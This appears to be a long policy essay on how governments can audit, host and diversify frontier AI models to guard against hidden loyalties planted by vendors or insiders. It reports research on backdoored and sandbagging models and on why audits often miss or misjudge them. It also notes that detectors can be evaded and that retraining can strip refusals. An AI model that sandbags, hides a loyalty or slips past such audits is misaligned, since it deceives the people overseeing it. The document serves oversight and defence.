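That tool does not need the weights. A second model writes many different openings, and the model under investigation continues each one as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read the model's internals did worse overall, partly because the agent misread or ignored their output. These results are encouraging for customers without the weights, but a hosted service may not allow plain-text continuation, and a portal that adds its own system prompt makes it even harder.

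Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. In the hardest group, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so these figures do not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. A real customer would also have to work out which of the ten guesses, if any, was correct.

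Narrower loyalties are harder to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tested models that favoured one politician. Scripted questions exposed nothing unless the auditors knew the politician's name, even if they knew what kind of conversation would bring the loyalty out. When they knew the name, at best 17% of one model's answers exposed the loyalty. A tester can ask again, and if the answers were independent, ten attempts would give about an 84% chance of at least one exposure. But in three other versions, the rate per answer was about 3% at most.

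It therefore seems worth testing for loyalty to each likely beneficiary by name, as Banerjee suggests, although trying every combination of person and circumstance would be too expensive. The models in this experiment also encouraged violence on the politician's behalf, which a tester would immediately recognise as wrong. A slanted intelligence summary would be much harder to spot. Screening the training data is also an incomplete solution, because customers rarely see it and studies in 2026 found that screening can miss harmful examples.

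### What testers with the weights can find

Testers can misjudge models even when they have the weights. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment, led by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a team had the weights of five models. Two of the models were sandbagging, which means performing worse than they could, and three were not. After up to 160 person-hours, the team had judged only one model correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the non-sandbagging models was sandbagging, and it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers.

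In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models. Training a sandbagging model on one worked example of a test question is enough to restore its full performance on that kind of question, but the same training also improves some models that aren't sandbagging. The team correctly identified Cedar as sandbagging and one other model as not sandbagging. It ran out of time to try the technique on the task where the other sandbagging model was underperforming, and lost confidence in its earlier, correct verdict on that model. It finished with correct verdicts on two of the five models.

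One team and five models are too few to give a reliable detection rate. The rules also stopped the team from comparing the models with one another or working out which public models they came from. A government, by contrast, can compare a new version with the one it already uses. The team raised false alarms because some models with no hidden behaviour had odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages while reasoning. An official who already wanted to exclude a vendor could present similar oddities as evidence of a hidden loyalty.

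Automated scanners have had better results on simpler problems. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that relies on the tendency of models with backdoors to memorise the examples that taught them the behaviour. The scanner extracts fragments of those examples, looks for recurring phrases, and checks whether any phrase takes over the model's attention and makes its answer unusually predictable. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors and raised no false alarms. It works best when the backdoor always produces the same reply, and Microsoft warns that it may miss other types. It could therefore miss a secret loyalty, which may have neither a fixed trigger phrase nor a fixed reply.

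Khilar's own method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the model it came from and looks for a word that the changes affect unusually strongly. This does not require running the suspect model. In very small models, the method picked out part of the trigger phrase in all 14 cases. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knew the method in advance could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

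*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary requests, then looks for requests on which the two still differ. In one test case, close to what an agency would worry about, the suspect model had a hidden political slant that appeared only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position.

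For each model, the method ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked. Its ranking scored 0.32 for the model with the political slant and as much as 0.80 for another, on a scale where a perfect top ten scores 1 and a random one about 0.02. Relevant prompts rose towards the top, but a person would still have to read them and work out what was wrong. The researchers had also made sure the collection included some prompts close to the hidden cues, so the method might do worse on a collection without them.

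Shenoy and colleagues instead trained an add-on that makes a model describe its own habits. An agent using it identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of runs on the AuditBench models. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for theirs, so the improvement may be tiny. The add-on also sometimes makes a model describe habits it doesn't have. In Shenoy and colleagues' test on the two sandbagging models from the British experiment, 33% of answers described sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of answers from models that were not sandbagging. On the reconstructed model with 52 habits, the add-on revealed 16 of them but never the objective behind them. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that the add-on's success ranged from 0% to 100% across a small set of other models.

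| Method | Access needed | Size of models, in parameters | Hidden behaviour found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent using chat | Prompts | 70 billion | 35.5% of runs, with ten guesses each | Not measured |
| AI agent using plain-text openings | Prompts outside the chat format | 70 billion | 58.0% of runs, with ten guesses each | Not measured |
| Scripted questions about a loyalty | Prompts | 1.5 to 32 billion | None without the beneficiary's name; up to 17% of answers with it | None after human review |
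| Human team looking for sandbagging | Weights, then permission to train | 70 billion for the two sandbaggers | 1 of 2 in each phase | 3 of 3 innocent models, then 2 of 3 |
| Scanner for trigger phrases | Model files | 0.27 to 14 billion | 36 of 41 models | None |
| Comparison of weights | Weights, the original model and several clean relatives | About 0.4 billion | 14 of 14 models | None in 6 clean models |
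| Comparison of activations | Activations and a clean model | Mostly about 7 billion | Ranks prompts but gives no verdict | Not measured |
| Self-description add-on | Weights and the original model | 70 billion | 59% of runs, with ten guesses each | Frequent |

Several of these methods need a clean model for comparison, and the buyer of a frontier model might have to get one from the vendor it is checking. If the vendor had planted the behaviour early, the "clean" model could contain it too. Shenoy and colleagues tested a similar situation with two behaviours. The add-on revealed a behaviour in 8% to 10% of answers when the original model already had it, and in 22% to 26% when the behaviour was added later.

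### What government testers look for

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to detect hidden backdoors in finished models. It focused on finished models because organisations often acquire them without seeing how the developer trained them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes what the programme learned.

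Methods that examine weights were fast but got much worse as models grew. Working backwards to find the phrase that sets off a backdoor was probably the most successful approach, though it needed far more computation. In one round on language models, four teams' detectors scored perfectly. Evaluators then tried them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the results varied widely, with the worst close to guessing. Ordinary models also had accidental weaknesses that looked like deliberate backdoors and caused false alarms. The programme did not test frontier models, and its report describes large language models as an unsolved security problem.

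The government has published only an outline of how its evaluators test a version before approving it. The Defense Department's tests of Claude and GSA's standard test suites and checks for ideological content should catch poor performance or an obvious political slant. The public descriptions do not include scanning weights, comparing activations or asking the model about particular beneficiaries, though agencies may do some of this in secret.

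Such tests would probably miss a narrow loyalty. In the experiment, the loyal models' responses to everyday requests were statistically almost identical to the original models'. More testing time might not help much. Even Hegseth's 30-day target for new models would allow far more than the 240 person-hours the British team had, but that team's main difficulty was knowing which evidence to trust.

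Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a permanent team or certification body to attack models before deployment. They also want organisations to check where a model came from, filter what goes into it and watch for unusual behaviour afterwards, because they do not think any single safeguard is enough.

### What a passed test is worth

How much a passed test should reassure a buyer depends on how often the test catches the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in a hundred has a backdoor. If a scanner catches 36 out of 41 backdoored models and never flags a clean one, a model that passes has about a one in 800 chance of having a backdoor. With a test that catches 59% and also never flags a clean model, the chance is about one in 240. If the hidden behaviour is a loyalty and the testers don't know whom to ask about, scripted questions may leave the chance at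 one in a hundred.

Detection is probably less likely than these figures suggest. The rates come from models that researchers altered in known ways, and most of those models were much smaller than a frontier model. A capable attacker would also check the altered model against published detectors before delivering it. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient inspection of the weights. Khilar points out that these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, and that backdoors planted through ordinary training may be easier to find.

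A buyer whose model passes ordinary acceptance tests can reasonably believe that it does the tested work well enough and has no obvious, widespread bias. If someone with access to the weights has also scanned the model, the buyer can be fairly confident that it does not contain a simple backdoor of a kind the scanner has caught in models of similar size. Neither result is good evidence that the model has no loyalty to a particular person. The results also apply only to the version and system prompt tested, so an integrator that rewrites the prompt has in effect delivered an untested system.

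The government could measure how good its own testers are by giving them a mix of clean models and models with known hidden behaviours, without saying which are which. TrojAI evaluated detectors much this way, and Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models publicly. If an agency's testers found three of ten hidden behaviours and wrongly flagged two clean models, a buyer would know roughly how much to trust their approval.

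## Models run on government hardware

A test covers only one version of a model, so the result is more useful if nobody can change that version afterwards. This is one attraction of on-premises deployment, in which the model runs on machines the government controls. The vendor can no longer control the model remotely, but it can still influence the model through training, new versions and any staff it sends to help. Three purchases made in 2025 show that the amount of control the customer gains varies a good deal.

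### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons, announced in January 2025 that it would install an OpenAI reasoning model on its Venado supercomputer. In May an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. By late August the laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network, where scientists from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share it for work such as studying how plutonium ages (NNSA (2025)).

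The laboratory has a copy of the weights and runs the machine. The machine has no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI cannot update the model remotely. Someone has to bring in a new version, and the laboratory or its parent agency presumably decides whether to install it. The terms for ending the contract are not public. If OpenAI withdrew, its model would probably keep running, and the two sides would have to argue about whether the laboratory still had the right to use it.

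OpenAI has less control here than it would over a hosted service, but staff at Los Alamos still came to depend on its model. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing there, told Vox, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". A hidden bias in the model could affect all three laboratories. Such a bias would be of little direct use in a coup, though, and weapons scientists can check many of the model's answers against experiments and other calculations.

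When the government moved Venado to the classified network, it also cut off several research projects that had been using the machine. Owning the hardware meant that OpenAI couldn't take away those scientists' access, but their own managers still could.

### Google's air-gapped cloud for NATO

On 24 November 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced a multi-million-dollar contract with the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which provides the alliance's technology. The agency bought an air-gapped cloud for a centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, that studies the lessons of Russia's war against Ukraine. Breaking Defense reported that this version of the cloud includes Google's Gemini models.

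Google installs its hardware in a data centre of the customer's choice, according to *Google Cloud Secures Sovereign Cloud Contract with NATO* (Oladimeji, 2025). If the centre uses Gemini, a copy of the weights is therefore stored there, but NATO may have no right to copy, inspect or retrain them. The terms are undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell who approves updates or whether NATO could keep using Gemini after the contract ended, when it might lose both the hardware and the updates.

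Reports differ on who runs the system. The Stack's *Google follows MOD deal with air-gapped NATO cloud win* calls it a managed service, which usually means the supplier does much of the maintenance. Infrastructure Brief's *NATO signs Google deal for sovereign AI cloud* reports that NATO keeps operational control. Both could be right if NATO decides who uses the system and for what, while Google's staff maintain the machines.

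Google Cloud describes the isolated platform it offers the US Defense Department as "physically located and managed by Google". An air gap blocks access from outside networks but not by on-site administrators, who in this case work for the company that trained the model. A Google executive who wanted to alter the system would need help from cleared staff on site. That would be much harder than changing a public chatbot, but still possible.

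*CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar plan to run the cloud of CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, inside data centres accredited for highly classified work. An intelligence agency that used it would have a secure building but would still rely on contractors to run the computers.

Isolated networks can also share a weakness if they run the same model. Google won a contract for secret and air-gapped work with Britain's Ministry of Defence ten weeks before the NATO deal. If the British, NATO and American systems all ran the same version of Gemini, anything Google had trained into it would be present in all three.

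### Mistral and the French armed forces

On 8 January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, an AI company based in Paris. The agreement also covers affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission (Marchandon, 2026, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*). Mistral said its software would run on France's own infrastructure, "ensuring full control over critical data and technologies". The agreement lasts three years, and the ministry notified Mistral of the award in December 2025 (Army Recognition, *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*).

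The ministry had already ordered a classified AI supercomputer for a site at Mont-Valérien, outside Paris. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces (2024) promised that the machine would not be connected to the internet and that only French citizens with security clearance would maintain it. These terms are stricter than an air gap alone because they also restrict who can maintain the machine. The supplier was a partnership of the French company Orange and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the American company that built Venado. France therefore still needed an American company to get its computer, though that company cannot switch it off from abroad.

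The ministry's defence AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the Mistral agreement and so probably approves new versions. Mistral will also fine-tune models on defence data, which means training them further on it. This should make the models more useful, but someone who fine-tunes a model on a ministry's own files can read the names of officers and units that a plotter at the vendor would otherwise have to guess.

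The ministry can reduce this risk by having its own engineers carry out or supervise the training. It would also control the added training data, which helps because auditors have found hidden loyalties much more easily by examining such data than by questioning the finished model. AMIAD planned to have 300 staff by 2026, about three-quarters of them in technical jobs. Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, said in an interview (French Ministry of the Armed Forces, *Bertrand Rondepierre*) that France could then do the work itself if it lost access to a technology, but he conceded that producing everything in-house was unrealistic.

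Mistral has published the weights of some of its models and kept others proprietary. When the agreement ends, the ministry could keep using a published model under its licence, but it would need a contractual right to keep using a proprietary model or a version tuned on French data.

| | Los Alamos | NATO | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | On the laboratory's supercomputer | On Google hardware in a data centre NATO chooses, if it uses Gemini | On French infrastructure |
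| Who operates the machines | The laboratory | NATO and Google, in an unknown division of labour | The ministry; cleared French citizens maintain its classified supercomputer |
| Who approves updates | Probably the laboratory or its parent agency | Unknown | Probably AMIAD |
| If the contract ends | The copy would probably still run, but the right to use it is uncertain | Unknown | Depends on each model's licence |

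### Open-weight models

An open-weight model can give an agency much firmer rights. Under a permissive licence, the agency can copy the weights to as many machines as it likes, retrain them, and keep using them if the developer goes bankrupt or falls out with the government. It doesn't need the developer's help to replace a broken machine or move the model to another cloud.

The agency can also check that nobody has given it a special version. It can compute a short fingerprint of the weights file, which changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the fingerprint of the public file. If the two match, the agency has the same model as everyone else. A developer who wanted to plant a hidden loyalty would then have to put it in the public model, where outside researchers could find it. They might well miss a narrow loyalty, but more people would be looking than at a classified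 model. This protection weakens once the agency or a contractor fine-tunes the model, because the new weights no longer match the public file.

Two companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements, Reflection and Nvidia, could supply such models. Martin described Reflection as a start-up making open-source AI, but it had not publicly released a model by July. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker but also publishes open-weight models under the name Nemotron. Signing the two companies gives the department an option it did not have with Claude, but the option will remain mostly theoretical until the department puts one of their models into serious use.

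Nvidia would also be an odd choice for an agency trying to depend on fewer companies. Its chips power Venado and will power Mission and Vision, the next two supercomputers planned for Los Alamos (NNSA (2026)). Installed chips keep working after a dispute, however, so Nvidia would have more power over a laboratory's next computer than over its current one.

The models that come with these rights are less capable. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the strongest closed ones, and the leading companies had even better models that they had not released. This lag hardly matters for summarising reports or drafting letters, but it matters much more for defending a network, because an attacker with a newer model may find a flaw that the defender's model misses.

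The best open-weight models were also Chinese, so an American agency that excludes them accepts a wider gap. The agency could allow them at first and ban them later, but a contractor can download an open model without telling anyone. The government would then have to find the copies before it could remove them.

Running a Chinese model on an isolated American machine removes some of the danger, because the developer cannot receive the data or change the weights. Any response the developer had already trained into the model would remain, as it would in an American model, and tests for narrow loyalties are too weak to rule this out. Excluding Chinese models is therefore reasonable for classified work but harder to justify for a tool that sorts public comments.

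### Keeping an old version

An agency with its own copy of a model can refuse every update. This prevents anyone from slipping in a change through a new version and gives users time to learn the model's mistakes, but the agency also keeps the model's original flaws. A reader commenting on *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a post about Los Alamos, complained of o3's "willingness to bluff about almost anything" and hoped that scientists had used it only for tasks they could verify. OpenAI can correct such behavior in a later model, but Los Alamos won't benefit until someone delivers and installs that model.

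Security fixes are a separate difficulty. An agency can patch ordinary flaws in the software that runs the model without changing the model itself. But some weaknesses are in the weights, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in a document the model is reading, and fixing those requires retraining the model or adding a filter. If the same version is on public sale or free to download, an attacker can practise on it for months, knowing that the government's copy has not changed. The attacker would still have to get such a document onto the classified network.

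The capability gap also grows. Suppose an agency chooses an open-weight model that is six months behind the best closed one, spends three months testing it and replaces it once a year. Assuming open models stay six months behind, the agency would be about nine months behind just after each replacement and 21 months behind just before the next. Testing faster or updating more often would narrow the gap, but each new version brings back the risk that freezing the model was supposed to remove.

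Hardware ages too. Venado was the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer in August 2025 and 22nd when Vox described it the following spring. Los Alamos now keeps a supercomputer for three to five years, down from five or six. A laboratory with an older machine may be unable to run a new model at a useful speed, even if the vendor is willing to supply it.

A better policy than freezing is to keep the approved version in service while testers give its successor the same tasks, and then to store the old version as a fallback. This takes extra computing power, but if someone discovers a hidden loyalty in the new version, the agency can return to the old one in hours instead of spending months switching to a different vendor's model. The fallback doesn't help if the vendor planted the loyalty in both versions.

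### Who gains from control inside government

An agency that wants a vendor's model to refuse less has to ask the vendor, which leaves a record. Biddle reported the Pentagon's proposal that OpenAI supply models with "minimal refusal rates". The proposal became public because it had passed between the Pentagon and OpenAI, and a journalist could sue for the documents.

If the department had held its own copy of the weights and had permission to retrain them, it would not have had to ask. Engineers can often remove much of a model's tendency to refuse with a modest amount of further training. On an isolated network, a model trained to refuse to help overthrow a civilian government would keep refusing only as long as nobody there retrained it. Retraining would take a small technical team and some computing time, and it might happen without anyone outside the building hearing of it.

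According to The Intercept, OpenAI's February 2026 amendment provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. These engineers give OpenAI some influence over how its system operates, and a plotter at the company might try to use them. But they are also outside the chain of command and might object if they saw the system used unlawfully. An agency that removes them becomes less dependent on OpenAI but loses people who might notice unlawful use.

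France concentrates control in a similar way. AMIAD builds some of the ministry's AI and oversees the Mistral agreement. In June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest, which allows exceptional purchasing procedures that can take weeks instead of months. She put AMIAD in charge of applying them (French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026)). This arrangement makes sense for a country worried about depending on Washington, but a minister who wanted to misuse the ministry's models would need the cooperation of only one agency, whose director answers to the minister.

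Running models on government hardware is a good defence against a company's chief executive and against a foreign government that can put pressure on the company. It may be a worse defence than a hosted service against a president or minister, because it removes a company that could have refused. A head of government already commands the army, so a democracy that takes over the model weights without adding its own checks could become more exposed to a coup.

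### Checks on changes to the model

One possible check is two-person approval, which the United States already uses around its nuclear weapons. A machine would load new weights, a new system prompt or a new filter only if two officials had each digitally signed that exact file. An engineer acting alone could not install an altered model, and neither could one official who had been bribed or threatened.

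The rule achieves little if both officials have the same boss. Two of Emil Michael's subordinates at the Pentagon, for example, would be a weak check on an order from him. The second signature should come from someone he cannot dismiss, perhaps an inspector who reports to Congress. NATO could require approval from officials of two member countries.

If a model begins to misbehave during an operation, one duty officer should be able to switch it off or restore the last approved version without waiting for a second signature. Installing a new version would still require two signatures. An official could abuse this emergency exception by restoring a version with a flaw they wanted to exploit, so the agency would have to withdraw approval from any version it knew to be faulty.

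Logs like those Forethought proposed could show whether officials had followed these rules. The logs should be outside the agency's control, because anyone able to alter a model might also be able to delete the entry recording the change. If the contents are too secret to share, an outside body could hold only a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log. Inspectors with clearance could later check the agency's copy against it for changes.

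A fingerprint cannot show that a request was unlawful, so an independent inspector would have to read at least a sample of the log. The inspector would need a security clearance, which the executive branch normally grants and can take away. Congress could protect inspectors' access by law, but even then they might read the log days after a coup that took one night. The signature rule works faster because the machine will not run an altered model, as long as the official who gives the order does not also control the machine's list of valid signatures.

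## Requirements to use several vendors

A multi-vendor requirement is a rule that an agency must use, or be able to switch between, models from more than one company. A second vendor might help an agency that has approved a bad model and would otherwise have nothing to replace it with. Two signatures can keep an altered model off a network, but they don't solve this problem. American rules and bills mostly stop short of a multi-vendor requirement and instead direct agencies to avoid vendor lock-in.

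### What the rules require

Vought (2025) warned agencies against "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor" in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The memorandum applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025 and to renewals after that date. It does not cover the intelligence agencies or AI that forms part of a national security system, so it excludes command and control platforms such as Maven.

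Agencies must include terms against lock-in in their AI contracts, but Vought largely let them choose the terms. His examples include portable data and models, rights to code the vendor writes under the contract, and transparent prices. Agencies must also secure the right to test a system regularly with data the vendor cannot see. In the memorandum, Vought advises but does not require agencies to raise lock-in when they invite bids and to make vendors return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly.

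Portability is less useful for a rented frontier model than for ordinary software. An agency can take its documents, prompts and test questions to a competitor, but it can't take the model's weights. The required terms make it easier to leave a vendor, but they don't ensure that the agency has an alternative.

The main law for the armed forces is the defence authorisation act for 2026, which took effect on 18 December 2025. Section 1533 creates a team under the Pentagon's chief AI officer to assess models. The department must assess its major AI systems by 2028, and the team closes by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. Section 6602 directs the intelligence agencies to draft template contract terms that reduce dependence on proprietary information and make systems easier to connect. The agencies don't have to use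 these terms, according to Tech Policy Press.

The act also encourages a modular open systems approach, in which engineers build a system from parts with published connections so that the buyer can replace one without rebuilding the rest. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* predicts that contracts will more often require this approach as a result, but notes that Congress left out a "right to repair" that some members wanted.

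The Defense Department has had problems before when it lacked such rights. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office found that the Army and Air Force had less freedom to change how they maintained the C-17, the F-22 and other equipment because they had not secured the technical data. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes a guide the department published in August 2025 to help its contracting officers avoid similar problems with AI. The guide advises them to obtain rights to modify and upgrade AI systems, in some cases without the original contractor. They still have to negotiate for those rights, and a company whose main asset is a secret set of weights is unlikely to sell the rights cheaply.

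### The competition bill and the 2027 defence bills

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, introduced the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act in December 2024. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Congress never enacted the bill. The senators reintroduced it on 15 May 2025, with a companion bill in the House.

The U.S. Senate's *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* would require the defense secretary to hold a competition for every purchase of cloud computing, data infrastructure or foundation models. Each competition would have to favour modular systems and reduce barriers for small companies. It would also have to prioritise technology that works across several clouds, "unless doing so is infeasible" or would seriously endanger national security. The department would report each year on concentration in the AI market. The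 bill would not require the department to use more than one model vendor, so a single company could win every competition.

The bill had made no progress by March 2026, according to the unofficial site congress.wiki. But *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027, has a section with the same heading as Warren and Schmitt's main provision, "Ensuring competition in artificial intelligence procurement". Their proposal may therefore be advancing as part of a much larger bill that Congress has to pass. Section 1646 of the committee's bill concerns including "alternative models" in the department's generative AI platform, which is closer to a multi-vendor requirement than anything in M-25-22.

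A House subcommittee took a different approach in its text for the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would require a standard process for testing and approving AI systems and adding them to the department's shared platforms at several levels of classification. It would also require a registry of each system's versions, performance and security status. The department would have to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise and deploy a system, and aim to finish within 30 days of the system's public release. Faster approval would make a second vendor more useful in an emergency, provided testing stays thorough.

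The full House Armed Services Committee approved its defence bill on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Lawmakers were apparently still working on the legislation in October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees.

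| Measure | Status | Duties | Aims and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Covers new contracts since 30 September 2025, except for national security systems and intelligence agencies | Contracts must contain terms against lock-in and allow regular testing | Raise lock-in when inviting bids; require a return to an older version if a new one fails |
| 2026 defence act | Law since 18 December 2025 | Assess major defence AI systems by 2028; draft model terms for intelligence agencies | Use of the model terms |
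| Competition bill | Reintroduced in May 2025; not enacted | Would require a competition for each purchase | Would give priority to multi-cloud technology where feasible |
| House text for 2027 | Subcommittee text from May 2026 | Would require a standard approval process and a registry of versions | Deployment within 30 days of public release |
| Senate bill for 2027 | Reported by committee on 15 June 2026 | Has sections on AI competition and alternative models | |

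### The Navy and Microsoft's cloud

A duty to hold competitions can come too late to give an agency a choice of vendors. In 2025 the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which builds and maintains the Navy's ships, needed a new contract for the cloud platform that holds its programme data. The Defense Department already had a joint cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and in April NAVSEA asked all four whether they could take over the work. Amazon, Google and Oracle replied that they could not support the whole platform as it stood, or could not do so in the time available. NAVSEA gave Microsoft the contract without a competition, for one year with options for two more.

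NAVSEA explained the decision in its *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions*. Its engineers had built the platform entirely with Microsoft's own tools for databases, encryption keys, monitoring and networking. NAVSEA had verified only Microsoft's service for moving its data, in the necessary volume, between networks at different classification levels. Another company would have to rebuild the platform "from the ground up" and put it through security approval again. NAVSEA estimated that this would cause a delay of at least 36 months, at a cost redacted in the published version. It would also have to pay for both platforms during the move. Fifteen groups within the Navy relied on the platform for work that included weapons testing, wargaming and tracking which ships were ready for sea.

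NAVSEA wrote this document to justify avoiding a competition, so it had a reason to emphasise the difficulty. Even half the time it estimated would be far longer than the six or seven months the Pentagon needed to replace most of its classified use of Claude. Palantir had designed its software to work with different models, while NAVSEA's programs depended on Microsoft's products at almost every step.

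Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025) reports that G2OPs, a small business, won the competition for the earlier contract in 2021 and that Microsoft supplied the underlying services. The Navy could have replaced G2OPs much more easily than Microsoft. The competition bill might not have changed the outcome in 2025 either, because NAVSEA had already described moving Microsoft's applications to another cloud as "infeasible", the word the bill uses for its exception.

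NAVSEA now plans to package its applications in open-standard containers, which bundle a program with its supporting software so that it can run on different clouds. Doing this is cheap at the start but expensive after four years, so a rule against lock-in is most useful before an agency builds anything.

### Three ways to use several vendors

An agency can assign **a different vendor to each network**. It might use Gemini for unclassified office work, ChatGPT for intelligence and Grok for logistics. This arrangement is easy to run because each group of users learns only one model, and it limits how far any one vendor's mistake or hidden loyalty can spread. But each network still depends on a single vendor.

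With **a standby vendor**, the agency uses one model and keeps another ready for the same work. The standby needs security approval, access to the same data, and prompts that staff have already adapted to it. The agency also has to practise switching. If a headquarters switched to its standby for one working day every three months, it would find the broken connections and learn how long the change takes. A contract with a second company doesn't provide any of this. A stored older version of the first vendor's model is a cheaper but weaker fallback.

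**Cross-checking** puts the same question to two vendors' models, and the system acts only if their answers agree. This works best for questions with short answers, such as whether a vehicle in a photograph is a tank. Two summaries of the same report will differ in wording, so the agency would have to ask both models a narrower question, such as which units the report names. Cross-checking is the only one of these arrangements that can reveal a hidden loyalty in a model before anyone suspects it.

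### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agency has four possible vendors, and each has a 5% chance of being compromised, meaning that a plotter secretly controls how its model behaves. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one vendor is compromised is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. The chance that two particular vendors are both compromised is 0.05², or 0.25%.

The vendors' risks may not be independent, because the same plotter might reach several companies. A correlation of 0 means that the risks are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that either all the vendors are compromised or none is. If each vendor has a 5% chance of being compromised and the correlation is 0.3, the chance that both vendors in a given pair are compromised is 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 1.7%. That is nearly seven times the 0.25% chance for independent risks.

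The table's figures for three or four vendors come from the beta-binomial model, because the correlation between pairs does not fully determine them. This standard method treats the vendors as sharing an unknown level of risk.

| Arrangement | What goes wrong | Independent | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor for four networks | The plotter controls all four | 5% | 5% |
| A different vendor for each network | The plotter controls at least one | 18.5% | 12.7% |
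| A different vendor for each network | The plotter controls all four | 0.0006% | 0.5% |
| Standby vendor | The main model is compromised | 5% | 5% |
| Standby vendor | Both models are compromised | 0.25% | 1.7% |
| Cross-checking, two models | A harmful action gets through | 0.25% | 1.7% |
| Cross-checking, two models | The plotter can block a proper action | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Cross-checking, two of three must agree | A harmful action gets through | 0.7% | 3.4% |

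The average number of compromised networks is 0.2 whether the networks share a vendor or each has its own. Using separate vendors replaces a small chance that all the networks are compromised with a larger chance that at least one is. This is a good trade if a plotter needs several networks at once, but a bad one if controlling the army's planning network would be enough.

A standby model helps only after someone has noticed a problem with the main one. If testers or users catch half of all compromised models in time, the chance that the agency ends up relying on a compromised model falls from 5% to about 2.6%, or 3.3% with the correlation. Most of the remaining risk comes from compromised models that nobody catches, so better detection would help more than a third or fourth vendor. A plotter who controlled the standby could also spread a false rumour about the main model to get the agency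 to switch.

Cross-checking protects much better against harmful actions, but it lets either model block a proper one. An agency should choose the rule to suit the task. For a missile strike, it should require both models to agree, because a wrong strike is worse than a delayed one. For a warning that soldiers are moving towards the parliament, it should pass on an alert from either model. If both had to agree, a plotter with one compromised model could suppress the warning.

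The figures for pairs are probably a little too pessimistic in one respect, because two compromised models help a plotter only if they serve the same side. If a foreign government had corrupted one and the company's chief executive the other, the models would often disagree.

### Evidence that models fail alike

Cross-checking also assumes that the second model won't make the same mistake as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested this on more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on four-option questions would agree a third of the time. Errors were especially similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture. Larger and more accurate models,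 which are the ones governments want to buy, also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models also tended to favour similar models when grading their answers.

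Open-ended writing has the same problem. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Two models writing an intelligence assessment might likewise leave out the same unusual explanation, and an officer comparing the two assessments would take their agreement as confirmation.

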